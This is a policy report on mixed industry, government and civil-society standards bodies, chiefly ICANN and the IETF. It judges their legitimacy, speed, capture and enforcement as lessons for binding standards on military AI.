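# Standard-setting bodies that mix industry, the military and civil society: their track record and its lessons for binding AI standards

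## What are these bodies, and how can their record be judged?

Standard-setting bodies write the technical rules for many everyday services, such as how a phone company hands a suspect's calls to the police, how far a power company must keep trees from its lines, and which computer a web address leads to. Some of these bodies are purely commercial. In others, companies share the work with government security agencies, public-interest groups, or occasionally both. The track record of these mixed bodies now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments, companies and the public disagree about who should limit its use by armed forces, or by governments on people in their own countries.

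The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, objects to leaving military rules "in the hands of one private company", a remark from the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. Toh and Mullins (2026), who quote him in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think the underlying problem is that the government has handed too much of its technology to private firms, and that it should rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee AI. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), wants Congress to write limits on military use of AI into the annual defence authorisation act.

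The American public leans weakly towards the companies. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 US adults commissioned by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. It found that 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would require companies to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) also found a plurality on the companies' side among 1,541 registered voters. But when ITIF's respondents were asked whom they trust with decisions about AI, the most popular choice was an independent scientific or ethics review board, at 22%. The military and AI companies drew 14% each, and a quarter of respondents were not sure. These results are tentative, since more than half of the sample had heard little or nothing about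 the dispute.

One possible answer is a multi-stakeholder standards body, in which companies, governments and civil society each have a recognised part in making the rules. Civil society means public-interest groups, academics and users who speak for neither a company nor a government. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has a modest version under way. Through its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, it has invited all of these groups to draft guidelines for companies that supply military AI. The guidelines will be voluntary, and contributors take on no commitments. Evidence on whether a mixed body can make rules backed by penalties comes mainly from older bodies in other fields.

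### What a standard is, and what makes it bind

A technical standard is a written specification of how a product, system or procedure must work or be tested. The US government's official definition, in *Revised Circular A-119* (2016) from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers test methods, measurements, terminology, labelling and management practices, but excludes codes of ethics and standards of personal conduct. An AI principle such as "keep a human in control" is therefore an ethical commitment until somebody specifies what the human must see, how long they have to act and how a tester would check.

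Private committees write most standards, and engineers whose employers pay for their time do most of the drafting. Governments write some of their own, but US policy discourages it. Federal agencies must prefer standards from voluntary consensus bodies in their regulations and purchases, unless that would break the law or be impractical, and an agency that uses a government-only standard must report why. This rule applies to every executive department, including the Pentagon. The exception for impractical standards is broad, because the Office of Management and Budget counts a standard as impractical if it would not serve the agency's needs.

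A standard alone does not oblige anyone to follow it. The *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reproduces the World Trade Organization's wording, under which compliance with a standard "is not mandatory" while compliance with a technical regulation is. A binding standard is one whose breach brings a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or removal from a system. A voluntary standard can become binding without any change to its text when a regulator cites it in a rule or a buyer writes it into a contract.

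Advice to a government is even weaker than a voluntary standard, because it has no effect until an official acts on it, whereas engineers can put a standard into effect themselves by building to it.

### Four kinds of body

Open standards groups let anyone take part, and their standards are voluntary. The best known is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write the rules computers use to exchange data online. Its standards are influential because equipment that doesn't follow them may not connect.

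Other bodies control something that companies need and bind them by contract. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) oversees the internet's system of names. A company that wants to register names directly under endings such as .com must sign an agreement with ICANN and can lose its accreditation if it breaks the terms.

An advisory committee recommends rules to a government, which can ignore its advice. Examples include the technical advisory committees (TACs) that advise the US Commerce Department on export controls. Their influence depends on how much officials need their members' knowledge.

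Certification schemes check companies against a standard and grant or withdraw a certificate. The scheme for private armed contractors works this way. Its force depends on clients refusing to hire uncertified firms.

Three further cases combine private or outside expertise with state power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, issues encryption standards after taking outside comment. The telephone industry drafted the US wiretapping standard, and the power industry drafts the reliability standards for the North American grid. Both industries worked under a statutory backstop, a law that lets a public authority approve, reject or enforce standards written by a private body.

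### Who sits where

Calling a body "multi-stakeholder" does not settle who has power in it. *Use and Abuse of MSism* (2013), which traces the term's history, finds that people use it in two basic senses, either that all groups take part on an equal footing or that one lead party decides after consulting the rest. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* objects to using the term as a yes-or-no label, because some processes called multi-stakeholder are not very open.

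It makes more sense to grade each group's level of participation. In the table, a group has a vote if it shares in the decision, a seat if it sits among the members or drafters without a deciding vote, and a voice if it can comment, advise or petition.

| Case | Companies | Civilian government | Military, police or intelligence | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Vote | Voice, through its own advisory committee | Nothing of their own | Vote |
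| Internet standards groups | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| US encryption standards | Voice | Decides (NIST) | Seat (National Security Agency) | Voice |
| Export-control TACs | Seat | Seat; Commerce Department decides | Seat | Voice at open sessions, seldom a seat |
| Armed contractors' code | Vote | Vote | Nothing of their own | Vote |
| US wiretapping standard | Vote | Regulator settles challenges | Voice (FBI) | Voice, by petition to the regulator |
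| Electricity reliability standards | Vote | Vote; regulator approves | Nothing of their own | Vote, for small customers |
| EU standards for AI | Vote, through national delegations | European Commission requests and accepts them | Nothing | Voice |

Few bodies include industry, the military and civil society as equals. Among these cases, only the armed contractors' association gives companies, governments and civil society equal shares of the vote, and even there the armed forces have no separate place. The internet groups' rules treat everyone alike, since people join as individuals and nobody casts a formal vote, but attending takes time and money that company engineers have and campaigners often lack. The last row has a different gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely,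 so standards written to support it impose no duties on military systems.

The wider field looks similar. *The New Regulators* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, uses their database of 45 international standard-setting bodies, most of them in farming, consumer goods, mining and energy. Of the 44 that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 43 included both companies and civil society, and only 19 included any government. Seven had equal numbers from industry and civil society.

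### Four tests

Legitimacy is the belief, held by the people a body affects and by others, that it has the right to make its rules. Researchers can study this belief by asking people about it. For *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 people active in internet governance, 467 of them ICANN insiders, and had them rate their confidence in ICANN's workings from very low to very high. A parallel survey put a similar question to 860 political and social leaders around the world. About half of those leaders did not know or gave no answer, and the researchers left out the general public because so few citizens have heard of ICANN. Surveys like these measure goodwill among people who know a body, which falls short of public consent.

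Conduct is stronger evidence. A company or ministry that loses an argument may comply, or it may sue, walk out or lobby for a rival body. If it complies when it could have gone to another body, that is probably the best available sign of legitimacy.

People also accept a body's authority for different reasons. Political scientists distinguish legitimacy that comes from participation ("input"), fair procedure ("throughput") and results ("output"). *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt 2019) judges procedure by how accountable the policy-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open the process is. A committee of company engineers can win acceptance solely by producing a standard that works, even if outsiders never saw a draft.

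OMB's criteria for a voluntary consensus body are mostly about procedure: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, which it defines as general agreement short of unanimity. A body could meet them all and still write a bad standard. It could also be open to affected people who never take part because they cannot afford to or do not know the body exists.

A standards body's speed should be measured over two periods, from the first proposal to the finished rule and from the finished rule to its use. Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* measured the first period for a random sample of RFCs, the document series in which the IETF publishes its standards. The average was three years and four months. The drafting group's work took two years and ten months of that, while final review and editing took three to four months each, so quicker editing would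 save little. The second period is harder to measure because many published internet standards never come into wide use. For a binding standard, it ends when a breach can first be penalized.

Revision also takes time, so a regulation that cites one edition of a standard can keep that edition in force after engineers have moved to a newer one. OMB requires agencies to review such citations. Many commenters on its draft favoured a review every three to five years, but AI developers replace their models far more often.

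Capture is control of a rule-making process by one interest, commercial or governmental, at the expense of the people the process should serve. The easiest evidence to count is the number of seats each interest holds. ANSI (2021) gives a rule of thumb for the committees that approve standards: no interest should hold more than a third of the seats where safety is at issue, or a majority elsewhere. A committee split evenly between companies, governments and civil society would just meet the stricter limit. However, Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, finds that balance, openness and consensus have no generally accepted definition and that practice varies from one body to the next.

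Head counts can mislead. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that one group outnumbered every other by at least two to one in 40% of the bodies they could assess, but they warn that equal numbers do not guarantee equal influence. Civil society members may lack the money to prepare for meetings or the technical knowledge to contest a draft. Some bodies compensate by requiring each group to support a decision by, for example, a two-thirds majority, which protects a small group better than extra seats would.

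Finding out who wrote the text and whose objections changed it is more revealing, but it requires drafts, comment logs and names, which are not always public. Some contributors to UNIDIR's framework, for example, have chosen to stay off the published list. Winning an argument doesn't prove capture either, since the winner may have been right. Showing capture requires evidence that somebody the body should have served was left worse off.

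Enforceability is the practical power to detect a breach and impose consequences for it. The obvious measure is the number of breaches found and penalties applied, but a count of zero could mean either that everyone complied or that nobody checked. The quality of the checking therefore matters as much as the count. OMB calls this checking conformity assessment, which ranges from a supplier's own declaration to sampling, testing and inspection.

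In the database of 45 bodies, 41 evaluated their members' compliance and 35 had some power to punish, but only 15 published the evaluations. One of the 35, the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which covers oil and gas companies that hire security guards, relied entirely on members' self-reports. All of this information comes from the bodies' own websites and shows which powers existed, but not whether anyone used them. A later study by MSI Integrity was more critical. According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, the study found that such bodies can be useful for engaging companies but are weak at holding them to account.

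### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few for statistical analysis, and there is little larger-scale research to draw on. *Multistakeholderism* (2019), a review of two decades of academic and policy writing, found few studies that compare several bodies or issues, and little large-sample or survey data.

The sample is also skewed towards open bodies and conspicuous failures, because every case is well documented. Some bodies publish their debates, and courts, legislators or journalists investigated others after something went wrong. A committee that had done competent classified work for decades would be missing from the sample, and military AI could well end up with such a committee.

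The stakes also differ. A company that loses a ruling on internet names loses money, whereas a general who accepts a limit on a weapon may believe that it puts soldiers' lives at risk. An agency running a surveillance programme can also keep a breach secret. Companies' compliance with ICANN is therefore weak evidence that a defence ministry would comply with a similar body. It is safer to carry over single design features, such as group-by-group voting or a regulator's power of approval, than whole institutions. It is also safer to score each feature on each of the four tests separately, because a feature that helps prevent capture may slow decisions, as a veto does when a party uses it to delay.

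## How does ICANN make rules, and are they accepted and obeyed?

ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California, founded in 1998 to manage the parts of the internet that need a single coordinator. Most of its work concerns the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Two people who type the same name reach the same site because their computers rely on one master list, the root zone. It lists every ending in use, such as .org and .uk, and where to find the directory for each. ICANN manages changes to that list. It also hands out blocks of numerical addresses to five regional bodies and keeps the tables of code numbers that IETF standards refer to.

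ICANN can set terms for the companies that sell domain names, but it doesn't control what a website contains or who can get online. A registry runs a domain ending and keeps its directory, as the American company Verisign does for .com. Registrars sell the names to the public. Both need a contract with ICANN to deal in generic endings such as .com or .shop, but country endings such as .uk mostly follow local rules.

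### How a policy becomes binding

Policy for the generic endings starts in the Generic Names Supporting Organization, one of ICANN's three supporting organizations. Its council asks ICANN's staff for a report on a problem, then votes on whether to open a formal process. A working group with members from companies, civil society, governments and the technical community drafts recommendations, publishes them for comment and revises them. The chair judges whether the group has reached consensus, much as chairs do in the internet standards groups. The recommendations then go to the council for a vote, and finally to ICANN's board.

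The council votes in two houses, one for registries and registrars and the other for everyone else. A policy that binds registries and registrars normally needs two thirds of each house, or three quarters of one and a majority of the other, so these companies can block a policy on their own. Non-commercial groups hold six of the thirteen votes in their house, so they need at least one ally to block one.

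If a policy has that level of support, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two thirds. Once the board adopts it, every registry and registrar must comply, because their contracts commit them to obey later policies on a list of permitted subjects, which does not include prices.

Governments sit in the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). When its members agree on advice without a formal objection, the board can reject it only with 60% of its votes and must then look for a compromise. Police help draft rules through this committee. According to the GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), its four delegates to a current working group on malicious domain names include an FBI official and a member of the Greek police. Civil society also has some influence on the group, since the council had the group's charter revised after non-commercial members objected to the draft.

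The armed forces have an operating role but no vote on policy. Twelve organisations run the thirteen root servers, which supply other computers with the contents of the root zone. The US Defense Department runs one and the Army Research Laboratory another, a legacy of the Pentagon's funding of the early internet. All the operators publish the same list, and digital signatures help other computers detect tampering. The operators sit on a committee that advises ICANN's board and community. Neither military operator can add an ending, remove a country's ending or write the rules for registrars.

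### The end of US oversight

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department, whose staff checked each change before it took effect. Many other governments disliked this arrangement. In March 2014 the department offered to give up its role if ICANN's community could design a replacement, provided that no government or intergovernmental body would be in charge. The design took two years. Four US states sued to stop the handover, a federal judge in Texas declined to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

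While the contract lasted, the department could have given the work to somebody else, and that threat kept ICANN in check. To replace it, the community gained legal powers over the board. Five groups, which represent generic endings, country endings, regional address bodies, individual users and governments, can together remove directors, reject budgets, veto changes to the bylaws and take the board to independent review. Dismissing the whole board requires support from four groups and no more than one objection. Governments have the same say as the other groups, except when the dispute is over the board's acceptance of their own advice.

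The US government still has some influence. The Commerce Department has a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names, and ICANN remains subject to American courts and California charity law.

### Confidence, and distance from the centre

Jongen and Scholte surveyed confidence in ICANN between 2017 and 2019, soon after the handover. On a scale from 0 to 4, ICANN's staff averaged 3.11 and its board members 3.00. Community members who take part in policy work averaged 2.45, about halfway between moderate and high. Informed outsiders, who work on internet governance but not at ICANN, averaged 2.18. The drops from board and staff to community members, and from community members to outsiders, were statistically significant, but there were only 62 outsiders, all from a single UN-backed discussion forum.

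The political and social leaders in the parallel survey answered on a shorter scale, from 0 to 3. Those with an opinion gave ICANN an average of 1.7, which placed it fifth among fourteen international institutions, slightly ahead of the World Bank and well behind the World Health Organization. Country averages ranged from 1.93 in the United States to 1.27 in the Philippines. In both surveys, civil society gave the lowest scores or tied for the lowest.

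Among ICANN's participants, confidence differed little between sectors. Government members averaged 2.58, registries and registrars 2.45, and civil society 2.39. Jongen and Scholte had expected the domain companies to be the most confident and governments the least, given how much influence each has. If anything, they found the reverse, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

Participants also rated other bodies, giving the IETF 3.14, national governments 1.96 and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency run by states, 1.50. That ranking partly reflects the sample, because people who give weeks of their time to a non-governmental body probably already preferred that kind of body.

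Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, also used the 467 interviews with ICANN's board, staff and community to test whether inequality damages this confidence. The interviewers first asked people to explain their confidence in ICANN, so that questions about inequality would not steer their answers. They then asked which groups had more influence at ICANN, by language, region, ethnicity, age and gender, and how much of a problem any imbalance was.

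Most participants saw large imbalances. On a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (the greatest), they rated the advantage of fluent English speakers at 2.21 on average and that of richer regions at 2.18. Gender had the lowest average, at 1.13. Women saw a larger gender gap than men did, and participants from poorer regions saw a larger regional gap. On average, participants considered the language and regional gaps moderately problematic. These views had almost no relationship with confidence in ICANN, even among disadvantaged participants, except that concern about regional inequality was associated with lower confidence.

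Jongen and Scholte conclude that ICANN's insiders sympathise with demands for equality but are unlikely to insist on it. This result may instead reflect who was sampled, as they partly acknowledge. The sample included only people who had attended at least three of nine recent meetings, so it missed those who never came or soon gave up. A quarter of the 467 people interviewed were white men over 40 from richer regions with advanced English, and only five people were on the disadvantaged side of all five of these divides. Confidence in ICANN among people who stayed is therefore weak evidence of what those who were put off think.

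Applications to run new domain endings show a similar imbalance in who benefits from the system. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) lists 481 applicants in the latest round, seven of them in Africa and nine in Latin America and the Caribbean.

### Where the years go

How long a rule takes at ICANN depends heavily on the route it follows. The table compares two rounds of new domain endings, the rules on who may see a domain holder's details, and duties to act against malicious domains.

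| Rule | Work began | Text agreed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large round of new endings | December 2005 | 2007 | Applications opened January 2012 |
| Next round | December 2015 | Early 2021 | Applications opened April 2026 |
| Registration data | July 2018 | February 2019 | August 2025 |
| Duties against domain abuse, by contract | Draft published May 2023 | Companies voted by December 2023 | April 2024 |

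Agreeing on principles for the first round took less than two years, but turning them into a rulebook for applicants took more than four. Trademark owners wanted protection against copycat names, and governments wanted a say over sensitive words. Recommendations for the next round took five years, and the round opened another five years later. An ICANN working group can agree on a principle and leave the hardest details to be fought over later. In the IETF, by contrast, most of the delay in Huitema's sample came in the drafting group.

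The resulting market is large. ICANN received about 1,930 applications in 2012. The latest application window ran from 30 April to 12 August 2026 (ICANN, 2026). Murphy (2026), in *New gTLDs*, put the initial fee at $227,000 per application. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reported that 1,610 applications remained by 17 November, 709 of them competing with at least one other. Formal objections can continue until March 2027, so anyone waiting to use a new ending will wait even longer than the gap between the two rounds.

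The second timeline began with a deadline set by the European Union. Registrars used to publish each domain holder's name, address and telephone number in an open directory called WHOIS, which police, trademark lawyers and security researchers relied on. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 with two years for organisations to prepare, made that practice unlawful in many cases. On 17 May 2018, eight days before the law took effect, ICANN's board issued an emergency rule that let registrars hide most personal details.

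An emergency rule of this kind can last only a year, so the community had to agree on a permanent one quickly. The working group met its deadline and delivered recommendations in February 2019. But the final policy did not take effect until August 2025, so companies spent seven years following a stopgap written quickly under pressure. One part of the policy was still unsettled in spring 2026. *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) lists continuing staff work on "urgent requests", in which police ask for a domain holder's identity because, for example, someone's life is in danger.

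Domain abuse shows most clearly the choice between making policy and negotiating contracts. ICANN uses the term for phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers and similar technical harms. In October 2020 the GAC saw broad support for action. A council team recommended a narrow policy process in 2022, but the council did not launch one until December 2025. The working group aims to publish its first report by February 2027. Meanwhile, ICANN and the companies negotiated amendments to their existing contracts, and these amendments became enforceable less than a year after the draft was published.

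The faster route gave outsiders less influence. The GAC supported the amendments but asked for changes to the definition of abuse, the reporting duties and the consequences of a breach. ICANN put the original text to a vote of the companies, and 80% of registries and 94% of registrars approved it. The board decided that no revisions were necessary.

### The attempted sale of .org

ICANN's income comes almost entirely from fees on registries and registrars, so it depends financially on the companies it oversees. The best-known test of whether that dependence amounts to capture came in November 2019. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, agreed to sell the non-profit registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million domain names ended in .org, and many belonged to charities and campaign groups. The Internet Society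 wanted an endowment to replace its unpredictable income from domain names.

Critics were suspicious because ICANN had removed the limit on .org price rises a few months earlier, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change, and because Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and NTEN, a network of non-profits, campaigned against the sale, and several members of the US Congress objected. Opponents feared higher prices and an owner who might give in to governments or companies that wanted to take down websites that criticised them. Ethos offered to limit price increases for several years and to create a council to protect free expression.

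None of these critics had a vote. The powers the community gained in 2016 apply to ICANN's own board, budget and bylaws, not to the sale of a registry. ICANN's board made the decision because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control.

On 15 April 2020 the California attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged the board to refuse. The attorney general supervises charities in the state, including ICANN, and could have taken further action. The board refused on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a firm that answered to investors, to the $360 million of debt the registry would carry, and to the lack of a convincing plan to protect .org's users.

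The board turned down a deal that a well-connected buyer and a prominent internet institution both wanted, which counts against the strongest claim of capture. The outcome is less reassuring about ICANN's own safeguards. The board had spent months asking for information before the attorney general wrote, so it may have refused anyway, but nobody can tell whether the letter changed the decision. The critics clearly needed both a contract clause requiring ICANN's consent and a public official with authority over ICANN.

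Routine decisions provide less dramatic evidence of company influence. A team of volunteers from the ICANN community reviewed ICANN's security, as the bylaws require, and made 63 recommendations in 2021. By March 2024, according to the GAC, the board had rejected 38 of them. One batch of seven recommendations on domain abuse included proposals to name the companies with the most abusive domains and to publish complaint data. The board rejected six of the seven. It may have had good practical reasons, and the GAC acknowledged a procedural basis for some earlier rejections, but outsiders now have less information for judging the companies.

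### From contract to penalty

ICANN has contracts with registries and registrars, registries have contracts with registrars, and registrars have contracts with domain holders. ICANN has no contract with the holders themselves. If a domain hosts a fake bank, ICANN cannot take it down. It can only demand that the registrar act, and withdraw the registrar's accreditation if it does not.

Formal penalties are rare. ICANN's monthly figures (ICANN, 2026) total about 23,900 complaints against registrars in the year to July 2026. Staff closed about 19,300 of them as outside ICANN's remit. They sent about 2,100 first inquiries, 270 second notices and 60 third notices. ICANN issued 23 formal notices of breach and made 18 terminations. It also received about 3,400 complaints against registries, but issued them no formal notices.

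The steep drop after the first letter suggests that most registrars respond when ICANN contacts them. The figures also show that ICANN punishes unpaid fees most readily. Eleven of the 18 terminations came in April 2026, and Hedlund, who heads ICANN's compliance work, attributes them mainly to unpaid fees. Non-payment is easier to prove than a slow response to phishing, which requires a judgement about what the registrar knew and should have done.

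The 2024 amendments made that judgement enforceable. Registrars must now act promptly when they have usable evidence that a domain is used for phishing or another listed harm. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports 463 investigations and four formal breach notices under the new rules in their first 20 months. The registrar NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) cites later ICANN figures of nearly 530 investigations over two years. About two thirds led a company to stop the abuse, and the investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains.

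One case ended in termination, the final penalty. Hedlund (2026) gave the Estonian registrar Trustname until 6 August to correct its handling of abuse reports. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) reports that some of Trustname's domains had impersonated financial institutions and a tax agency. Trustname introduced new measures, but the share of its domains linked to phishing reports rose. After four breach notices between June and August, ICANN terminated its accreditation with effect from 11 September. The penalty is usable because ICANN moves a terminated registrar's domains to other companies, so customers keep their names.

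These figures do not measure how much abuse goes unpunished. ICANN's enforcement relies mainly on complaints, and its board told the GAC that compliance staff see only their own cases, not the whole market. In April 2026, Hedlund classed 93.8% of complaints as invalid. ICANN also audits selected companies and is developing a programme to look for abuse without waiting for a complaint.

National law also limits what ICANN can enforce. In May 2018 ICANN asked a German court to make the registrar EPAG keep collecting certain contact details, as its contract with ICANN required. EPAG argued that the new European privacy law forbade it, and the court refused ICANN's request.

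A company or group that believes the board has broken the bylaws can take it before a panel of independent arbitrators, whose decisions have been binding since the reforms of 2016. Amazon won a case under the older rules, after applying for the ending .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru had objected, and the board had turned the application down on the GAC's advice. In 2017 a panel held that the board should have judged the public interest for itself instead of deferring to governments, and the board let the application proceed in 2019. In a later case brought by the registrar Namecheap, another panel found that ICANN had breached its transparency commitments when it removed the .org price limits. The process works for companies that can afford lawyers and wait for years, but most domain holders can't do that.

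### Does the resource or the procedure secure obedience?

One explanation for ICANN's success is that it controls something nobody can do without. A registrar that loses accreditation loses direct access to .com and every other generic ending. A company could set up a rival root zone, but few customers would want its names because they would not work for most internet users. On this view, working groups and public comments contribute little to ICANN's success. The country endings support this view, because ICANN has little contractual hold over most of their registries and its policies on abuse and registration data do not bind them.

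The other explanation is that companies and governments obey because they had a say and regard the process as fair. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* found that participants' confidence in ICANN was correlated with their views of many features of its purpose, procedure and performance, although personal and social circumstances also mattered. Studies of this kind cannot show which came first, because people who already trust ICANN may judge its procedures more favourably.

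The registrars' 94% vote for duties to act against abuse looks like better evidence, since the companies were accepting new burdens. But governments had demanded action for years, and wanted it before any new domain endings appeared, so the companies may have preferred terms they had negotiated to terms written by a working group or a legislature.

Control of the root zone is enough to explain why a small registrar pays its fees and answers ICANN's letters, but not why governments leave that control with ICANN. The United States could have kept its contract in 2016, and other states could have pressed harder for a UN agency to take over. ICANN's procedures and restraint gave them reasons to accept a private body. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's country-code domain. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Taking sides in the war would have given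 many governments a reason to build their own root.

Military AI has no equivalent of the root zone. A developer expelled from a standards body could still sell models to defence ministries, unless the ministries' purchasing rules or a law required sellers to be members.

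## How do internet standards groups reach agreement, and how long does it take?

The IETF cannot cut off companies that ignore its standards, as ICANN can with registrars that break its rules. It has no members to expel, no contracts with the companies that use its standards and no inspectors. Even so, nearly every phone, browser and router follows its core standards. These include TCP/IP, the rules for splitting data into packets and delivering them, and TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic.

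### From military project to industry forum

The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, and for the design of TCP/IP in the 1970s. The department also required computers on the ARPANET to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. The IETF first met three years later, with 21 researchers attending, all funded by the US government.

Companies then came to make up most of the IETF's participants. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) cites IETF records of the 1990 meetings, which drew about 100 people each. About a third came from equipment and software vendors, a third from government, including the Defense Department, and over a quarter from universities and regional network operators. Private-sector participants rose from roughly half of the total in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Companies had far more reason to send engineers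 once the US government allowed commercial traffic on the internet in the early 1990s, and no rule pushed the military aside.

### How a draft becomes a standard

Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its authors revise it. To become an IETF standard, a draft normally needs a working group to adopt it. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the IETF's senior technical managers, approves each working group and its charter. The group debates the draft on a public mailing list and at meetings. It should make its final decisions on the list, so that people who could not travel can still object.

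The IETF does not vote, partly because it has no members and so no way to decide who could vote. Its chairs look for "rough consensus" instead. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that this depends on whether the group has dealt with the objections, not on how many people hold them. A chair should ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it invites complaints about taste.

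Resnick gives two extreme examples. In one, a hundred people support a draft and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, the group has no consensus. In the other, a few experts have answered a participant's objection, and the participant recruits a hundred co-workers to repeat it. If the newcomers have nothing to add, the chair can declare rough consensus despite their objections. In theory, then, a company cannot win just by sending more people. The group also lacks consensus if objectors give up from exhaustion, or if two sides agree to drop their objections to each other's flawed proposals.

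At meetings, a chair may ask supporters and opponents to hum in turn. The hum shows where to start the discussion and is not supposed to settle it. Resnick wrote the document as guidance and complained that many groups had drifted into counting heads. The method gives the chair wide discretion, and most chairs work for companies with an interest in the result.

Several checks limit that discretion. After the working group finishes, the steering group invites comments from the whole IETF and reviews the draft. Any steering group member can hold up the draft until the authors resolve a stated problem. A nominating committee chooses the steering group. The committee's ten voting members are drawn by lot from volunteers with a record of taking part in the IETF, and no more than two can have the same employer.

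Anyone who thinks a chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal to the steering group member responsible for that area, then to the full steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee of experienced engineers. These rules still come from the IETF's *Internet Standards Process* (1996). A replacement had reached its working group's final round of comments by July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

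### Why agreement takes longer than it used to

Simcoe tested whether commercial rivalry slows the IETF down, using 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The main analysis covered the 2,601 drafts revised at least once. Standards took an average of 774 days from the first draft to the last revision.

Delay can also have causes other than rivalry, such as a slow chair or a difficult technology. To separate these causes from rivalry, Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control. These go through the same steps as standards, often in the same working groups, but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. They took 595 days on average.

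Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email addresses on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations, nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each percentage-point rise in that share, the time taken to produce a standard increased by 7.8 days more than the time taken to produce the control documents. The private-sector share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercialisation added about eight months to a typical standard.

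The size of the effect depends on the method. It fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he corrected for contested drafts whose authors gave up on making them standards. It was strongest in applications and data transport, where companies had proprietary products to protect. But an email address is a crude sign of commercial interest, and a separate measure based on companies' patents showed no reliable effect on the gap between standards and control documents.

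Simcoe's explanation is a bargaining model in which each participant backs a different technology. The technologies improve while the committee talks, so some delay is worthwhile. The committee waits too long only if the winner gains a private advantage, such as royalties or a head start, and cannot easily compensate the losers. Relative to the control documents, standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed by about five months more than those written by companies. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade.

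Resnick's rule against trading objections keeps flawed ideas out of a standard, but under this model it also removes one of the easier ways to placate a company that is about to lose.

Later studies found that drafting continued to slow. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) measured all documents with usable records since 2001, and Huitema compared random samples of 20 documents from three different years.

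| Documents | Source | Median days from first draft to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 1998 | Huitema | 365 |
| Published in 2001 | McQuistin and colleagues | 469 |
| Published in 2008 | Huitema | 1,081 |
| Published in 2018 | Huitema | 1,221 |
| Published in 2020 | McQuistin and colleagues | 1,170 |

Commercialisation cannot explain most of the slowdown after 2001, because companies already supplied more than 80% of participants by then and their share had little room to grow. McQuistin and colleagues also ruled out document length, because the median barely changed. Slower documents went through more drafts, and authors were corresponding with more people. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015. More discussion may well lead to more revisions, but the study did not establish this.

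Some of the extra time improves the standard. TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption standard, took 1,576 days and 29 drafts. Huitema found that participants had built and tested several working versions before publication, that researchers had checked the design mathematically, and that trials on real networks had exposed problems when the text was almost finished. Other delays achieved nothing, as when a document advising against two outdated ciphers spent most of 280 days waiting because nobody pressed the steering group to decide how to label an older document.

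### Thirty years to adopt IPv6

TLS 1.3 spread quickly once it was finished. Major browsers adopted it, and by 2021 it protected a large fraction of TLS connections. IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing system, spread slowly. The IETF published the first specification in December 1995, about two years after it set up a team to choose a new design. Engineers knew that the older version, IPv4, would run out of addresses because it allows only about 4.3 billion.

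Measured only by time to publication, IPv6 would be among the IETF's quicker achievements, but its adoption has been slow. The central pool of IPv4 addresses was empty by February 2011, when hardly anyone used IPv6. Large websites and network operators switched IPv6 on together in June 2012, but fewer than 1% of Google's users were connecting over it at the time. By 2025, a little under half were.

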